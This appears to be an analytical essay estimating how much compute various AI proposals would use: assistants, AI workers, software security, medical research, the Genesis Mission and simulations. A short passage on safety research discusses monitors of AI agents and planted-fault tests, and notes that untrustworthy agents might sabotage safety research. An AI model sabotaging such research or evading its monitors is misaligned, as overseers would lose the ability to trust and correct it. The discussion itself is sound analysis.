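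Neuromorph starts from a scan of a human brain, fills in the missing details at random and simulates the result for a year. Each simulation takes about 10²⁵ calculations with a standard neuron model, so the budget allows ten billion attempts to find a version that learns something useful.

Kokotajlo used these projects to challenge Cotra's forecast of when AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra had estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI using 2020 knowledge, then projected when developers could afford it. The median estimate was about 10³⁵ calculations, which implies even odds that developers with that much compute would succeed. Kokotajlo put their chances at 90%. Someone who put the chances at 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

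The thought experiment therefore concerns what compute could make possible, regardless of cost. Its compute budget is about 100 million times the amount used to train GPT-6 Astra. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running at 30% of their rated speed, would need about 500,000 years to do that many calculations.

### Inputs without outcomes

One reviewer objected that the examples describe each project's inputs but leave readers to imagine the results. Skunkworks, for instance, would use six orders of magnitude of compute for better simulations and six for searching among designs, but Kokotajlo names nothing that engineers could then build. The large numbers are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what 50,000 generations of bureaucracies would achieve that 1,600 would not. The reviewer asked why, if the scheme was promising, nobody had tried a smaller version with GPT-3 for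 about what GPT-3 cost to train.

The reviewer did think Kokotajlo had asked a valuable question. Forecasters usually start with a technology and ask how much compute it needs. Starting with the compute and asking what else it could do may reveal an easier way to reach the same goal, or a better use for the compute.

Kokotajlo agreed that the post should have said more about outcomes, citing a lack of time and space and unease about publishing designs for powerful AI. The post was mainly meant to draw attention to the disagreement that most affects forecasts, and Kokotajlo had hoped that critics would explain why a particular design would fail. After hearing their arguments, Kokotajlo lowered the 90% estimate to 80%, mainly because models might stop improving with scale and long tasks might need much more training than expected.

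Another critic challenged a specific design, Neuromorph. The same search, scaled down to the roundworm *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons, would cost about $3, yet the critic knew of no convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, and that Neuromorph needs only a working brain, not a faithful copy. The critic answered that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost to only $300, and expected the real obstacles to be details that researchers discover only when they try.

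Of these proposals, Amp(GPT-7) has held up best. AI agents now divide large tasks among themselves, as they did in Anthropic's Fermat proof. But that success relied on a much better model than GPT-3 and on a proof checker that the agents could use to find out whether they were right. The proof doesn't show that more calls to the model would be valuable without such a check.

The reviewer's objection matters even more to someone deciding whether to buy compute. Four questions help turn a list of inputs into a case for spending money: how much compute the project would take, what else it needs, how anyone would check the results, and who would pay.

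### Altman's ten gigawatts

In *Abundant Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests that with ten gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or provide customised tutoring to every student on earth. He argues that the world should build enough that it doesn't have to choose between them, and wants a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, a year's output would cost $2.6 trillion, about 3.6 times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026.

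One can estimate how many tokens tutoring would require by multiplying the number a tutor produces in an hour by the number of students, but nobody knows how many it would take to cure cancer, or whether any number would be enough without new experiments.

In *Three Observations*, on the same blog, Altman makes a more general argument for investing on this scale. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, Altman writes, but the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially. The argument depends on how these two effects combine. If *C* is compute, intelligence is ln *C*, and value grows exponentially with intelligence at a rate *k*, then

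*value = e^(k · ln C) = C^k*

Ten times the compute brings ten times the value if *k* is 1, but only 3.2 times if *k* is 0.5. If capacity triples each year and hardware cost per unit falls by 23%, the total cost of the stock grows 2.3-fold, so value keeps up with cost only if *k* is at least 0.76. Growth faster than exponential would mean *k* keeps rising, and exponential investment would then always pay off eventually. Altman gives no measurement of *k*, and the value of many uses stops growing once the model is good enough.

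In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar makes a more cautious case. She writes that the company aims to add capacity "against credible demand", and that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and people's time.

### An assistant for a billion people

The compute needed for a permanent personal assistant is easier to estimate than that for the other proposed uses. OpenAI's models already have more than a billion active users, so a billion users is a realistic scale for the estimate.

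1. Suppose the assistant is always available and works for an average of one hour a day per person, answering questions, reading messages and carrying out errands.
2. At 35 tokens a second, Epoch AI's minimum speed, it produces 126,000 output tokens per person per day.
3. A billion people therefore need 126 trillion output tokens a day, or an average of 1.46 billion a second.
4. The newest Nvidia systems sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 6 billion tokens a second with the Kimi K2.6 model, if each request had 25,000 tokens of input.
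5. The assistant would take 24% of that capacity.

The result depends heavily on how much the assistant does and how much it has to read.

| Working time per person per day | Output tokens a second | Share of capacity, 8,000-token inputs | 25,000-token inputs | 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.12 billion | 0.6% | 2% | 24% |
| 1 hour | 1.46 billion | 7% | 24% | 290% |
| 24 hours | 35 billion | 175% | 580% | 7,000% |

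A model that needs four times as much compute per token would quadruple every share. With the longest inputs, an hour a day would then take nearly 12 times the capacity of late 2025. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, it will reach that level around the end of 2027. Operators would also need more capacity than average use requires, because people in the same region tend to be awake at the same time.

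Efficiency gains could reduce all these figures. OpenAI reports that better handling of context and earlier reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark while using a sixth as many output tokens.

Cost is a harder problem than capacity. With 25,000-token inputs, an hour's work uses about 3.2 million input tokens. If 90% are repeats that qualify for OpenAI's discount, the hour costs $0.27 at GPT-5.6 Luna's price, or about $99 per person per year at an hour a day. Terra would cost ten times as much. OpenAI's consumer revenue is now at most about $20 a year per active user. Unless prices fall, users, employers or advertisers would have to pay about five times that much even for Luna.

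The same calculation roughly supports Altman's figure for tutoring. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute in late 2025, ten gigawatts would power slightly more computing capacity than the Nvidia systems above provide. That could give a billion students more than four hours of tutoring a day with 25,000-token inputs, or about 24 minutes with the longest inputs. Schools could check the benefit with exams and randomised trials. But governments would probably have to pay for many of the students, who would also need devices and a reason to keep studying.

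An assistant that worked around the clock would write about 2.3 million words a day for each person. Nobody could read more than a small fraction of that, so most of the work would have to be useful without anyone reading it, like monitoring accounts for fraud. The assistant would also have to be reliable enough to act on its own.

### A billion AI workers

Work for employers could use more compute than personal errands, and employers have more money to pay for it. An energy engineer published a simple top-down model of this demand in 2026, which starts from the amount of human work that AI might do. The model assumes that AI needs about 12 million tokens, mostly input, to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. At $1.40 per million tokens, that work costs $17. If 60% of the price goes on running the model, 12% of that on electricity, and electricity costs $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, then

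*electricity per workday = $17 × 0.60 × 0.12 ÷ $0.06 ≈ 20 kilowatt-hours*

A billion AI workers, each working 250 such days a year, would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours, or 15% of the world's electricity. That averages 570 gigawatts over the year, far above McKinsey's central forecast of 156 gigawatts of AI data centre demand in 2030.

Estimating power use from chips instead of prices gives a much smaller figure. If one token in 26 is output, doing a billion workdays of work each day requires 5.3 billion output tokens a second. That is 89% of late-2025 capacity with Kimi K2.6, or 3.6 times that capacity with a model that needs four times the compute. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, the larger model would need about 31 gigawatts, an eighteenth of the price-based estimate. The power needed is probably between the two estimates, because real systems are busy less of the time than the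 chip-based estimate assumes, and token prices may be a poor guide to electricity use.

The number of tokens per workday is also very uncertain. The engineer's first version used 140 million tokens at $5 per million, about 40 times the current cost. A reader then pointed to records from SemiAnalysis, where eight hours' worth of analysts' work cost roughly $7 to $30 in tokens. Work that requires more judgement or more context may need many more tokens than analysts' reports and spreadsheets.

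If AI workers were reliable, employers would have an obvious reason to pay $17 for a day's work. Today they also have to pay someone to check the work. If a reviewer who costs $50 an hour needs an hour, the review costs about three times as much as the tokens. The proposal could absorb several years' growth in capacity, but only if models need much less supervision than they do now.

### Securing the world's software

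Better security has clear buyers, and the results of some security work can be checked quickly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed several security projects that would use AI. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust, a programming language whose rules prevent most errors in handling memory. Such errors account for about 70% of security flaws in programs written in the older languages C and C++.

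The project would need little compute. Writing 100 million lines would take 46 billion output tokens at the Fermat project's rate of 460 per line. The newest Nvidia systems of late 2025 could produce them in about six minutes, even with a model four times as demanding as Kimi. The tokens would cost around $3 million at Claude Opus 4.7's prices. IFP's whole budget is $100 million over five years, with about 70% for expert staff.

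IFP expects human review to take longer than the translation. Automated tests can compare the old and new programs on many inputs, but they may miss differences that appear only in unusual conditions. Maintainers then have to adopt the new version, and many do not know Rust.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix and that 0.5% of flaws lead to an incident costing $4.8 million, for an average of $27,000 per flaw. The project would therefore have to prevent about 74,000 flaws to save $2 billion. One developer who works on formal verification doubts that the most important projects have that many flaws left to fix. The widely used program curl, for example, had 23 published vulnerabilities in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

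Continuous scanning for new flaws could use compute for longer, because programmers keep changing the code and attackers keep improving. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a run with 50 million tokens cost about $10. At that price, searching each of 100,000 software components once a week would cost $52 million a year. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) calls for AI companies to provide at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted AI, along with $2.4 billion in direct funding over three years. That $1 billion a year would pay for about 19 searches of each component per week, yet it is less than 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn.

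Finding software flaws faster could just lengthen the list of known flaws unless someone installs the corrections. American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical updates to their equipment, according to IFP. Operation Patchlight would therefore give system administrators a permanent AI assistant that adapts each update to their own network.

Companies began paying for similar work in 2026. Anthropic gave participants in Project Glasswing, which include more than 40 companies, $100 million in credits to use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026) reports that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat then announced Project Lightwell, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. That is $250,000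 per engineer, perhaps a year's pay, which suggests that pay would account for most of the cost if all the engineers worked on the project full time.

Proofs of security would use more compute than scanning, and Anthropic's 123 verified libraries show that AI can now write them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk place to start, if there is a plan for people to adopt the verified code. It also recommends investing in tools that help people specify what a program should do.

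### Medicine and the limits of intelligence

Medicine offers the largest potential benefits, but it also depends most on things other than compute. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects them to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

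The compute might be available soon. If a million copies worked day and night at that speed, and each human workday took 12 million tokens, they would complete 30 to 300 million workdays every day. With a model four times as demanding as Kimi, this would take between 11% and 107% of late-2025 capacity. A more capable model might need much more compute per token, so these percentages could be too low.

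Amodei argues that extra intelligence would be unusually valuable in biology because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune systems, for 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. A better researcher might have seen that possibility much sooner.

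But Amodei doubts that AI could make biology 100 times as fast. Cells take time to grow, and one experiment often has to finish before anyone can design the next. Good data may not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits change slowly, and the laws of physics are fixed. In terms of the production function for AI research, intelligence and experiments are complements, so more of one is worth less without more of the other.

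If a drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of experiments and trials, eliminating the thinking time would still leave seven years. Amodei responds that AI could run many projects in parallel and choose better experiments, so each project needs fewer attempts. Parallel projects would produce more drugs a year, but they wouldn't make any single drug arrive sooner, and they would need more laboratories, animals and patients. Compute that tripled annually would grow 243-fold during a five-year trial, and no health system could increase patient recruitment that fast.

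More effective drugs could relieve part of this bottleneck. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible.

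Accurate simulations of cells could also replace some experiments. Amodei suggests that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, might predict what a drug will do in people and reduce the number of trials. This would use a very large amount of compute if it worked. But a simulation needs measurements to set its parameters and more experiments to show where it is wrong. For example, IFP's 2026 request for proposals notes that neuroscientists have invested heavily in mapping the brain's wiring but still lack data on the electrical properties of many cell types, so they cannot predict how a circuit behaves from its wiring alone.

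IFP's other science proposals also suggest that data is scarcer than compute. *The Launch Sequence* (2025) lists ten projects for accelerating science. Six would mainly collect or release data or automate laboratories, including a database of a million peptides for developing antibiotics and an archive of failed drug applications. A newer project, the Deliverome Project of May 2026, is about delivering treatments to the right cells. Even if AI designs an excellent gene therapy, doctors still cannot target most types of cell in the body.

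Some readers think Amodei gives these limits too much weight. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues that AI could have far more capability and compute than the essay assumes, and asks how anyone can be confident that it wouldn't get around most of the bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks AI could help invent faster experiments, build better instruments and improve the trial system. They disagree mostly about how quickly this would happen. The first few years matter most for the chips now on order, and new instruments and trial rules will probably take longer than that.

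Money for medical projects is increasing. IFP reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Drug companies would pay for promising treatments too, but they have less reason to fund open data that their competitors can use.

### National science programmes

The US government's Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads, aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) puts the initial programme at $5 billion. The first projects cover energy, basic science and national security (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). By October 2026 there were 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy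 Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The programme's suppliers provide some of its compute. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. This included $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chip designer AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. At $50 million per megawatt, $2.4 billion would build 48 megawatts of capacity, about 0.3% of what the four largest technology companies' investment in 2026 could buy. These gifts are also weak evidence of demand, because the companies gain publicity and future customers by making them.

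Individual grants are small by the industry's standards. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the second phase of the programme awarded $159 million to 12 projects, or about $13 million each. These grants have to cover more than compute. The government is also investing in autonomous laboratories, which could help relieve the bottleneck in experiments.

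Doubling scientific productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Counting papers would reward agents for writing more of them. Counting useful discoveries would be better, though recognising them may take more than a decade. The Genesis Mission may also take resources from work that AI depends on. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, its head, Darío Gil, disputed reports that the department is diverting other research funds to it. If the reports are right, some of the money for extra compute would come from experiments.

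IFP suggests using many AI agents with subsidised compute to go through a field's important papers, check the results and identify those most in need of a full replication. Agents could cheaply rerun a statistical analysis if the authors had shared their data and code, but they would need a laboratory to repeat an experiment on mice.

### Safety research and simulations

AI could also do research on its own safety. IFP wants agents that investigate whether a model has acquired unintended goals, and others that monitor AI systems as they work. Demand for monitoring would grow with the use of agents. If a monitor reads everything an agent reads and writes, and uses a tenth as much compute per token, it adds 10% to the agent's compute. A monitor as large as the agent would roughly double the total.

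Developers have more reason to pay for monitoring that prevents expensive accidents than for research that mainly benefits others. The results of this research are also hard to check. Researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see whether the agents find it, but agents that pass this test could still miss an unfamiliar fault. Untrustworthy agents might also sabotage the research. Tasks that are mostly engineering and have clear tests are therefore easier to hand over to agents than questions about what safety requires.

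Simulations of society could use almost any amount of compute. For example, a model could imitate a million people for a simulated year, with each person making 100 decisions a day and each decision using 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. One run would occupy the newest Nvidia systems of late 2025 for half an hour and cost about $100 million at Luna's prices, before any discount for repeated input. A thousand runs to compare policies would take three weeks and cost $100 billion.

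There is little reason to believe the results would be worth that much. The simulated people would behave as the model predicts people would, so all thousand runs could share the same mistake. A government could test the simulation on past events, but the model's training data may already include accounts of them. A small controlled trial of the policy would often be cheaper and more convincing.

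Engineering simulations are easier to trust because engineers can build the best design and measure it. But a search through a million designs tends to find designs that score well because of errors in the simulation, so better search also needs more accurate physics. Many of these simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which the newest AI chips do relatively slowly.

### How the proposals compare

The estimates below use the capacity of the newest Nvidia systems at the end of 2025.

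| Proposal | Compute | What else it needs | How to check the results | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant or tutor, an hour a day for a billion people | 24% of capacity, or nearly 12 times capacity with long inputs and a larger model | Access to accounts, devices, reliability | Users' judgement, exams | Users, advertisers, employers, governments |
| A billion AI workers | 0.9 to 3.6 times capacity, possibly much more | Reliable models, people to review the work | Review, customers' reactions | Employers |
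| Rewriting and scanning critical software | Well under 1% | Maintainers, security experts, installation of updates | Tests, proofs, expert review | Technology companies, governments |
| A million AI scientists in medicine | 0.1 to 1.1 times capacity | Laboratories, data, patients | Experiments, clinical trials | Drug companies, governments, foundations |
| Genesis Mission | No published total; $2.4 billion in tools and credits | Scientists, laboratories, data | Depends on the field | US government, AI companies |
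| Monitoring AI agents | 10–100% of the agents' own compute | Trustworthy monitors, researchers | Planted faults | AI developers |
| Simulating a million people | Half an hour of capacity per run | Data on real behaviour | Past events, small trials | Uncertain |

The projects with the clearest ways to check results and the most willing buyers, such as securing software, need little compute. Assistants and AI workers could use several times the computing capacity of late 2025 and have potential customers, but people will not give them that much work until they make fewer mistakes. Medical research is very valuable and has willing funders, but the pace of experiments limits how much compute it can use well.

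In *Compute at Scale*, the writer Andrew Mayne guesses that about 1,000 times today's compute would satisfy people's present ambitions. He compares the expansion to building a national road system. A country first builds the obviously useful main routes, then adds roads more selectively as it finds new needs. People's attention is also limited, though Mayne thinks the limit on useful compute is much higher.

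Mayne's number is a personal impression. If the stock of chips keeps growing between 2.6-fold and threefold a year, it will reach 1,000 times today's size in six to seven years. Even if the hardware cost per unit kept falling by 23% a year, that stock would cost about 150 to 190 times as much as today's. People might have uses in mind for all of it but be unwilling to pay that much.
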